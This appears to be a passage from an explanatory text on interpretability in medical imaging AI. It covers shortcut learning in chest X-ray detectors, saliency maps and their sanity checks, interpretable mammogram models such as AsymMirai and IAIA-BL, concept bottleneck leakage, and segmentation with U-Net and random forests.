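A network that builds its own variables can also build them from a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested the networks on other patients from both hospitals and on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

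A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. In the combined test, most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most of the others from the NIH, so recognising the hospital was often enough to rank a patient with pneumonia above one without it. A model that ignored the image and gave every patient their hospital's average risk had an AUC of 0.861.

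The network scored 0.815 on Indiana's X-rays, and it did no better within either of its own hospitals. The combined score of 0.931 had exaggerated its ability to detect pneumonia, so the fall doesn't mean that it performed worse on Indiana's X-rays than on those from its own hospitals.

To test whether unequal pneumonia rates encourage shortcuts, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate was always 5%, but its division between the hospitals varied:

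| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC, new patients from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. Its results in Indiana seem to have got worse, but only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction.

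Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided the final layer into 49 squares, an average of 36 could each identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

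Training and using a network within one hospital does not remove such cues either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

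### COVID-19 detectors and where their images came from

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a data set from 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first data set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

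The gap came from the data, not from the network's complexity. A simpler network had a similar gap, and so did a logistic regression on 1,024 variables from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The low risk that the Pittsburgh models gave to pneumonia patients with asthma also came from a fault in the data, and such faults can mislead simple models too.

DeGrave and colleagues then made *saliency maps*, heat maps of the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, image corners and shoulders, whose position differed between the sources.

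To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, at most 4 of 1,000 attempts had as large an effect. This is strong evidence that the network relied on the markers. The researchers used the maps to choose what to change, but the evidence came from changing the input and rerunning the network, as in a counterfactual explanation.

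### From gradients to Grad-CAM

The simplest saliency map shows each pixel's *gradient*, ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the score S changes as the pixel's brightness x increases. A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can be near zero for an important area if the score has already levelled off. *Integrated gradients* addresses this by adding up the gradients at many steps between a neutral image, such as a black one, and the real image. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that compares the real image with many COVID-negative X-rays instead of a single neutral image.

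Grad-CAM, which *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) describes as widely used for locating disease in chest X-rays, works on feature maps instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its features are the most meaningful ones that still have a position in the image. The method first gives each feature map k a weight, which is its average gradient over all Z squares:

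αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the disease before its conversion into a probability, and Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in square (i, j). The heat in each square is then

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

where the sum runs over all the feature maps. Replacing negative values with zero keeps only the evidence in favour of the disease.

Suppose an invented network has just two final feature maps of 2 × 2 squares. One responds to hazy patches and the other to clear lung, and the score for pneumonia is

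score = −1 + 2 × (average haze) − 1 × (average clear lung)

Both averages are 2 for the X-ray below, so the score is 1, which gives a probability of 73%. Adding 1 to the haze in one square raises the average haze by 0.25 and the score by 0.5, so α is 0.5 for haze. In the same way, α is −0.25 for clear lung.

| Square | Haze | Clear lung | 0.5 × haze − 0.25 × clear lung | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
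| Top left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |

The heat map highlights the bottom left square. The four values in the fourth column add up to 2, which is the score (1) minus the constant (−1). Chapagai and colleagues stress that, apart from a constant factor, this relationship holds for every network that ends by averaging its feature maps and taking a weighted sum. The map is therefore the same evidence as the score, arranged by position, and cannot be used to check the score independently.

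The heat map also doesn't show what the network detected. The names "haze" and "clear lung" are part of the example, and real feature maps have no names. The heat map would look the same if the first feature map responded to fluid, an old scar or a metal token in that square.

Selvaraju and colleagues accepted that accuracy usually has to be traded for interpretability, and they presented Grad-CAM as a way to avoid the trade-off. An earlier method produced similar heat maps but required a particular kind of final layer, and adapting a standard photo classifier to it raised the error rate from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged, but it avoids the trade-off only if its maps faithfully reflect how the network makes its predictions.

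### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new map at each stage. Since a network with random weights cannot recognise anything, a faithful map should change completely.

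Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network. Maps from *guided backpropagation*, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network. The positive and negative values no longer matched the original map, but a person comparing the pictures could easily have missed the difference.

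In another test, the researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The network had learned nothing useful for classifying new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that these results depend partly on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The original failure is therefore weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it first seemed. Passing such a test is still only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and misrepresent how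 the network uses them.

Other tests of faithfulness also have problems. One test reveals an image gradually, starting with the areas a map ranks highest, and measures how quickly the network's prediction returns. On chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports a score of 0.594 for Grad-CAM, below the 0.683 for revealing areas at random. The paper advises caution with this measure because the scores conflicted with its other results. Partly hidden X-rays also differ from anything in the training data, so the test may share the weakness that Hooker and Mentch found in shuffled variables.

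### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven kinds of heat map with reference outlines that two radiologists drew around ten kinds of finding. A separate group outlined the same findings to show how well people agree. The researchers measured how much each map overlapped with the reference, and the *hit rate*, the share of cases in which the map's hottest point fell inside the reference outline.

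Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods overall, but its average hit rate was 29% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the hit rate was 66% lower. When measured by overlap, Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

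The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the heat map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the networks used something other than the device, or the maps misrepresented what they used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison usually can't distinguish between these explanations. A perfectly faithful map of a network that relies on metal tokens would agree very poorly with radiologists, so agreement with radiologists doesn't measure faithfulness.

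Results from later studies differ on how well the maps match. Chapagai and colleagues found that, on 520 findings from the same collection, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 58% for a DenseNet-121 and 38% for a *vision transformer*, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. The radiologists' hit rate was 89%. In contrast, *HybridCATNet* (2026), which describes a network combining the two designs, reports an overlap of 0.81 between Grad-CAM and radiologists' annotations on 300 X-rays, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is surprisingly high for a coarse method. Limiting the task to pneumonia, which often fills a large area, may have helped, since Saporta and colleagues included small lesions.

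Some researchers have redesigned the network instead of the heat map. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer designed to show how much each patch contributes, and its maps change greatly when the network's weights are randomised. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) describes a chest X-ray network that classifies an image patch by patch. Its AUC over 14 labels was 0.902, slightly below the 0.911 of a standard network. A patch's score still doesn't show which property of the patch produced it.

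### Heat maps as a warning of mistakes

Hospitals might use heat maps to decide which predictions to distrust. A doctor would reject a prediction if the map highlighted areas outside the chest and feel reassured if it highlighted the lungs. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on 303,768 decisions from each of their two networks, using X-rays from hospitals in California and Vietnam as well as from the NIH, the source of the networks' training data.

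They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If the chest covers 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heat, the concentration is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. For the DenseNet-121, typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67, whether the reported finding was real or false. A confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles the disease, so its heat is in the chest too.

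The researchers then used AUC again to measure how well several signals separated correct findings from false ones. For the DenseNet-121 at the NIH, map concentration scored 0.484, no better than guessing, while the network's own confidence scored 0.646. In Vietnam, the scores were 0.618 and 0.685. The researchers also tested adding the maps to an error detector that already used confidence and that they had calibrated at the NIH. This did not raise the detector's AUC by more than about 0.01 at any hospital. In Vietnam, it made the detector for the DenseNet-121 worse, because concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Vietnam.

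The model's confidence was more useful in practice than its heat maps, but still far from sufficient. In Vietnam, 57% of the findings the DenseNet-121 reported were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50%. Two other explanation methods, LIME and Shapley values, also failed to identify errors reliably. The study tested only one way of summarising a map, and no radiologists looked at the maps, so an expert might notice details that the measure misses. Still, the study is strong evidence against trusting a finding because its heat map highlights the lungs.

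### Heat maps and tests at other hospitals

Testing a network at a new hospital requires X-rays with reliable labels, but it does not require explaining any prediction. Such testing was enough to reveal that the accuracy of the pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors had been exaggerated. It can also find faults that no heat map would show. At the California hospital, the DenseNet-121 still usually ranked patients with fluid in the lung tissue above those without it (AUC 0.83). But with the decision threshold chosen at the NIH, it detected less than 1% of the patients with fluid, compared with 42% at the NIH. The remedy was to choose a new threshold using local patients.

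A change in accuracy doesn't show what caused it. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a COVID-19 detector's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution. Shortcuts are only one possible reason for the drop. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the DenseNet-121's AUC rose from 0.829 on the NIH X-rays to 0.893 on the Vietnamese ones, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Vietnamese labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

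Outside tests can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital tested. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse, and do well at every hospital that treats patients this way. It could then miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If infection rates differ between men and women, a COVID-19 detector could therefore use sex to improve its results at both the original and the new hospitals. They conclude that outside testing alone is not enough and that explanations should be required before clinical use.

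They are right about outside testing, but heat maps are a poor safeguard against some of these shortcuts. A map can draw attention to a compact object such as a token or a tube, but it is much less likely to expose a cue spread over the whole image, such as sex or a scanner's contrast, because some of the heat will fall on the lungs anyway.

Researchers can look for such cues directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each respond to one kind of cue, and checks whether that cue alone separates positive from negative images. Sharpness and contrast each did in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. To check whether a model relies on chest tubes, a hospital could measure its accuracy separately on patients with a collapsed lung and no tube. Both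 checks require someone to suspect the cue first, and a heat map centred on a tube may prompt that suspicion.

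## Mammograms: neural networks built to be interpretable

The chest X-ray networks end in a simple weighted sum, but a doctor can't interpret its 1,024 inputs. Some researchers have therefore designed networks whose last steps use something a doctor can recognise, such as a difference between the two breasts, a resemblance to an earlier case or a named finding. Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable networks can work for images too, helped develop two such networks for mammograms, AsymMirai and IAIA-BL.

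### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mirai is a network that predicts a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years from a screening mammogram. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, its developers trained it on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. It works as follows:

1. An *encoder*, here a convolutional network, turns each of the four standard images (two of each breast) into feature maps.
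2. A transformer combines the four sets of feature maps.
3. Another part estimates the woman's clinical risk factors from the result.
4. The last layer adds up the risk year by year, so the five-year risk can never be lower than the four-year risk.

Mirai does better than older methods, but its accuracy varies between groups of patients. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes an independent comparison in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard model based on personal and family history. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an AUC of 0.63 for women in Mexico.

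Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, suspected that Mirai mainly compares the two breasts. They gave it examinations in which one breast was a mirror image of the other, and it rated these as low-risk even when they contained lesions that needed attention. The researchers then built AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's encoder but replaces everything after it with an explicit comparison:

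1. Flip the feature maps of one breast so that they line up with those of the other, and subtract one set from the other.
2. Combine the differences at each position into one number, using weights learned in training. If two equally weighted features differ by 3 and 4, the result is √(3² + 4²) = 5.
3. Find the position with the largest number and mark it on the mammogram.
4. Do the same for the second pair of images and average the two maxima. If they are 5 and 3, the risk score is 4.

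The comparison used mammograms from Emory University. Neither model had trained on the 16,314 women in the test, of whom 5,419 had enough follow-up for the five-year results. The AUCs were as follows:

| Women | Mirai, one year | AsymMirai, one year | Mirai, five years | AsymMirai, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| African American | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
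| White | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Under 50 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

AsymMirai, the interpretable model, was less accurate than Mirai overall, and the difference was significant for every period in Donnelly and colleagues' own tests. They call the two models' performance similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor guide to whether the models differ when both rated the same women. The accuracy gap was larger for African American women than for white women. Less than 4% of the data used to train the encoder came from African American patients. This may explain why both models did worse for them, but not why the gap was larger.

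### What a loss of 0.05 means for patients

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 200 of whom will develop cancer within five years, and offers extra scans to the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the scores of women with and without future cancer follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.71 would place about 60 of the 200 in the high-risk group. AsymMirai, with an AUC of 0.66, would place about 47 there, so about 13 more women who will develop cancer would get only ordinary screening.

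A similar calculation is possible for one-year risk. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026) describes a hospital that used Mirai to flag the 10% of women with the highest risk scores and expected about 60 cancers per 1,000 women flagged. Based on the one-year AUCs from Emory, AsymMirai would find just under 50. Some of these cancers are probably already present at the time of the mammogram, so the one-year figures partly measure detection, whereas both models are meant to predict future cancers.

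In return, a radiologist can see which difference produced AsymMirai's score. In one false alarm, a breast implant was visible in one image but left out of the matching one. In another, the patient was poorly positioned. A radiologist could quickly dismiss both warnings. Mirai correctly gave the woman with the implant a low score, but it put the other woman in the 84th percentile without showing why.

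Donnelly and colleagues also found that AsymMirai did much better, with a three-year AUC of 0.92, for women in whom it marked nearly the same place at successive screenings. This is weak evidence, because only five of the 549 women in that group developed cancer. That rate, 0.9%, was well below the 2.6% for the whole collection. Yet *VMRA-MaR* (2025), which builds the left-right comparison into a larger network, treats a difference that stays in place as a persistent abnormality and raises the woman's risk score. *STA-Risk* (2025) also tracks differences between the breasts over time, using a transformer. Both designs restore some of the complexity that AsymMirai removed.

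AsymMirai works better as a predictive model than as an explanation of Mirai. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so differences between the breasts account for only about half the variation in Mirai's scores. Using AsymMirai to explain Mirai would have the usual weaknesses of a surrogate model. A clinic can avoid them by using AsymMirai to make the predictions.

### Comparing an image with learned examples

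AsymMirai can show where two breasts differ, but not what the difference resembles. A *prototype network* compares parts of an image with parts of earlier images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in these steps:

1. An encoder divides the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 squares and describes each square with a few hundred numbers.
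2. The network compares every square with each of its prototypes, which are descriptions of patches from training photographs. There are ten for each species.
3. It converts the squared distance d between a square and a prototype into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a distance of 1 gives only 0.7.
4. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching square.
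5. It multiplies these similarities by weights, adds them up for each species and converts the totals into probabilities.

For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 for the bird's head and 4.4 for its wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 points to the woodpecker's total.

Training pulls squares towards prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph, so the network can show the user the example it used. A last round of training adjusts the weights.

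The effect on accuracy depended on the encoder. ProtoPNet was 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network with two older encoders, but 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate with four newer ones. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on cropped photographs to 84.8%, close to that of the best ordinary networks. But the combined model has about 6,000 prototypes, and combining ordinary networks usually makes them more accurate too.

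### Prototypes for breast masses

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted this design to masses that a radiologist has already located on a mammogram. The edge of a mass, called its margin, is an important clue to whether the mass is cancerous. A *circumscribed* margin is sharp and usually means the mass is benign, an *indistinct* one is blurred, and a *spiculated* one has spikes and often means cancer. IAIA-BL compares the mass with 11 prototypes of these three kinds of margin and uses only the resulting margin scores to predict cancer.

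The researchers first tried ProtoPNet without changes. It classified margins well but often relied on tissue outside the mass. A radiologist then marked the informative part of the margin on a small number of training images, and the researchers penalised the network for finding similarities elsewhere. They also averaged the nine best-matching squares instead of using only the best one.

The last step is a formula that anyone can read:

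score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

A logistic function converts this score into a probability of cancer. Readers can follow the formula and also question it. For example, the weight for indistinct margins is negative, although radiologists regard blurred margins as more suspicious than sharp ones. This may not mean that a blurred margin is reassuring, because the weight is less negative than the one for circumscribed margins and the three scores are probably correlated.

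On 78 test images from Duke University, IAIA-BL had an AUC of 0.951 for classifying margins, compared with 0.947 for an ordinary network with the same kind of encoder. For predicting cancer, IAIA-BL scored 0.84, the ordinary network 0.87 and radiologists 0.91. With so few images, chance could explain the 0.03 gap between the networks.

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, corrected an error in the ordinary network and tested the models on 103 images from Emory University:

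| Model | Margin AUC, Duke | Margin AUC, Emory | Cancer AUC, Duke | Cancer AUC, Emory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Original ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary network | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

One passage of the paper gives IAIA-BL's cancer AUC at Emory as 0.84, but this seems to be the Duke figure repeated by mistake. The margin results may have fallen partly because a single radiologist labelled the margins at Duke, while several labelled them at Emory. The cancer results are more reliable because they are based on biopsies.

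The researchers set each model's threshold so that it missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke. At Emory, IAIA-BL and the ordinary network both identified 26 of the 27 images of cancers. But IAIA-BL wrongly flagged 65 of the 76 images of benign masses as cancerous, while the ordinary network flagged 43. A clinic that followed these predictions would have done many more needless biopsies with the interpretable model.

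At Emory, nearly all of IAIA-BL's strongest similarities still fell inside the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the masses, though these boxes were fairly loose. At a second site, the share was 92%, compared with 43% or less for heat maps of the ordinary network. A radiologist who checked only whether the network was using the mass would therefore have found nothing wrong. Moffett and colleagues conclude that background tissue did not cause the fall in accuracy.

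### Predicting named findings first

IAIA-BL's margin scores also make it a kind of *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts findings that people have named in advance and then predicts the outcome from those findings alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to knee X-rays. The network first estimates ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then uses them to estimate the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that finding, and the predicted severity changes.

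Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training such a model:

- *Independent*: train the second step on the true findings.
- *Sequential*: train the first step, then train the second on its predicted findings.
- *Joint*: train both steps together, balancing errors in the findings against errors in the outcome.

They also used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify bird species.

| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
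|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network at grading knee arthritis but worse at identifying bird species. Radiologists use the same ten findings to grade arthritis, so a model limited to them loses little. A list of bird attributes may leave out details that distinguish similar species. People can also correct a bottleneck model's mistaken findings, which they can't do with an ordinary network, and in simulations these corrections made the bottleneck models substantially more accurate.

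### Information that leaks past the names

The joint model's advantage on birds may come with a loss of interpretability. A network usually outputs a probability for each finding, and that probability can carry information unrelated to the finding. Suppose the first step gives every knee with a bone spur a probability of 0.9 if the arthritis is severe and 0.8 if it is mild. A radiologist would read both as "bone spur present", but the second step can learn that 0.9 means severe. The prediction then depends on something in the image that the named finding does not describe.

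*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines this leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome y, c is the yes-or-no finding and ĉ is its predicted probability. If half of the knees with spurs have severe arthritis, knowing only that a spur is present leaves one bit of uncertainty. Also knowing whether the predicted probability is 0.8 or 0.9 removes that uncertainty, so one bit has leaked for these knees. Passing on only a yes or no reduces leakage, though *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some remains.

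IAIA-BL's developers finished training the margin scores before they trained the cancer formula, so the cancer labels could not reshape the scores. This precaution is only partial, because the formula uses the raw scores, which may still contain information beyond the type of margin.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a practical test. It trains one simple classifier on the true findings and another on the predicted ones, starting with the findings least related to the outcome. If the predicted findings work better than the true ones, they must contain extra information.

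A low leakage score does not prove that the named findings explain the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and finds the least leakage in ECBM, which scores 0.002 against 0.052 for the standard design. ECBM scores so low because it predicts the outcome from the image and not from its findings. But forcing a model to use only the named findings can substantially reduce its accuracy, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). A developer whose list of findings is incomplete therefore has to add to it, accept some leakage or accept more errors.

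### The unreadable encoder

All these networks still begin with an encoder that nobody can interpret. A prototype network shows which two patches matched and how much the match counted, but not why the encoder produced similar numbers for them. Two masses might match because both have spikes, or because both images have the same contrast. AsymMirai has the same limitation, since it shows where the features of the two breasts differ but not what those features are.

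Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this problem can affect ProtoPNet's decisions. They misled its comparisons with specially designed noise and with the faint distortions from JPEG compression. A person would see no relevant change, but the network's similarity scores changed enough to make its decisions incoherent. Hospitals use different scanners and image processing for mammograms, so this is a practical concern.

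One response is to explain the matches with another method. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does this for a trained ProtoPNet by estimating how much properties such as colour and texture matter to each prototype. These estimates can give a user more information than two matching patches do, but they are a post hoc explanation, which prototype networks were supposed to make unnecessary.

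Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, tried to make the encoder itself easier to interpret. They trained a new encoder on mammograms from 140,677 patients, many with radiologists' reports, to give each image and its report similar numbers. They then used it in both Mirai and AsymMirai. To explain a prediction, they used a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the 2,048 numbers for each patch in terms of 16,384 units, only some of which are active at once. They used Shapley values to find the units that raise the predicted risk. To describe one of these units, they switched it off and looked for the sentence in the radiologist's report that then matched the image less well. They used that sentence as the unit's description.

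This could reveal whether a high score depends on a suspicious mass or on something irrelevant. But some sentence will always show the largest drop, even if no sentence describes what the unit responds to. The Shapley values are also estimates from only 100 random orderings of the 16,384 units. The method gives doctors a plausible description of the encoder's features, but the description needs testing for faithfulness as much as any other post hoc explanation does.

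Supporters of prototype networks can reply that partial interpretability is still useful. A radiologist can reject a poor match, and a developer can delete a prototype that shows irrelevant tissue. Barnett and colleagues removed some such prototypes from IAIA-BL with almost no loss of accuracy. This reply depends on radiologists being able to tell a good match from a bad one, but Barnett and colleagues left studies with radiologists to future work, and the 2025 validation measured only the models.

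## Segmentation of images and of customers

The networks for X-rays and mammograms give one answer for a whole image, whereas image segmentation labels every pixel, for example as "tumour" or "not tumour". This produces an outline that a person can compare with the image. In marketing, segmentation means dividing customers into groups, usually using tabular data.

### The Dice score

The usual measure of a predicted outline is the Dice score, which compares it with a reference outline, often one drawn by an expert:

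Dice = 2 × shared pixels / (predicted pixels + true pixels)

Suppose a network marks 100 pixels as tumour and an expert marks 120, with 90 pixels in common. The Dice score is 180/220, or 0.82. A perfect match scores 1, and two outlines that do not overlap score 0. Some studies instead report *intersection over union*, which divides the shared pixels by all the pixels in either outline. Here it is 90/130, or 0.69.

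Plain accuracy would be misleading. If a tumour covers 0.2% of a 256 × 256 pixel image, a network that marks nothing as tumour classifies 99.8% of the pixels correctly, but its Dice score is 0.

The same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for small objects than for large ones. If a predicted square extends one pixel too far on every side, the score is 0.98 for an object of 100 × 100 pixels but only 0.82 for one of 10 × 10. Scores from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

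### Forests on hand-made features against U-Net

Biologists often segment microscope images with ilastik, a program that turns each image into tabular data for a random forest:

1. Apply a set of filters that give every pixel a number for the brightness, edges or texture around it. Blurring the image more before filtering captures a wider neighbourhood.
2. The user draws a few strokes over each kind of object.
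3. A forest trains on the marked pixels, with one row per pixel and one column per filter, and classifies all the others.
4. The user adds strokes where the result is wrong and trains the forest again.

U-Net, the most common neural network for image segmentation, learns its own filters. It shrinks its feature maps in steps to take in more of the surroundings, then enlarges them back to full size. At each step of the enlargement, it combines them with the earlier maps of the same size, which preserve the exact position of edges. A later version, nnU-Net, adapts its settings to each new data set.

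Neural networks and random forests perform almost equally well in some comparisons. Sheneman, Stephanopoulos and Vasdekis (2021), in *Deep learning classification of lipid droplets in quantitative phase images*, trained both on 4,000 images of yeast cells at a time and tested them on 1,000 others. U-Net, a neural network, had a Dice score of 0.867, and a random forest with 80 filters had a score of 0.856. The reference outlines came from a slower, largely automatic method, so this small difference may be weak evidence of which method outlined the droplets more accurately. But U-Net's droplets were smoother and rounder, while the forest's sometimes had ragged edges or holes.

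U-Net is usually further ahead. *High-throughput image analysis with deep learning captures heterogeneity and spatial relationships* reports scores of 0.88 for U-Net and 0.74 for an ilastik forest trained on the same images of kidney cell nuclei. The forest could not reliably outline more complicated structures, such as damaged kidney tubules. *A Modelling and Evaluation Framework for EuroCrops-Driven Sentinel-2 Crop Segmentation* (2026), which maps crops from satellite images, also reports a forest well below U-Net. Giving the forest the average and spread of the neighbouring pixels helped only a little.

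Forests do better when labels are scarce. With only 1,000 training images, Sheneman and colleagues' U-Net could fail to mark any droplets, whereas the forest still worked. This was partly due to the training procedure, and the researchers expected that adding altered copies of the images would fix it. More recent networks need far less data. *How Much Data Do You Need?* cites a review in which nnU-Net did best among several U-Net variants on sets of fewer than 100 images. Still, *Automated segmentation of microtomography imaging of Egyptian mummies* found that hand-made features worked better than U-Net on a few rare materials, such as the teeth of a mummified dog, although U-Net did better on almost everything else.

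A forest trained on a few images may not work on others. In *Homogeneous image-based digital immunoassays with high error tolerance*, researchers trained seven forests, each for a group of 5 to 10 similar images, and used their output to train a single U-Net for all the groups. In *A deep learning pipeline for mapping in situ network-level neurovascular coupling*, Rozak, Mester and colleagues (2026) could train their ilastik forest on only three images of blood vessels in mouse brains, because it never finished training on more. The forest found 89% of the vessel pixels on average, but only 37% of the pixels it marked were vessel. Two neural networks trained on more images did better, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data.

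### Forests that borrow a network's features

The forest's main weakness seems to be its hand-made features. Seifi, Dalle Nogare and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureForest*, kept the forest and the user's strokes but replaced the filters with features from SAM2, a large network for outlining objects. The average Dice scores were as follows:

| Object | Forest with filters | Forest with SAM2 features | With outlines refined by SAM2 |
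|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria in a fly's brain | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Mitochondria in breast cancer cells | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Filtering units in a human kidney | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Membrane around a mouse embryo | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

For the breast cancer cells, a U-Net trained on eight fully outlined slices also scored 0.78. A user took about 2 hours 20 minutes to label data and train the forest, without outlining any slice completely. *Evaluating Vision Foundation Models for Pixel and Object Classification in Microscopy* (Teuber, Archit and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on five data sets that features from large pretrained networks consistently beat hand-made ones.

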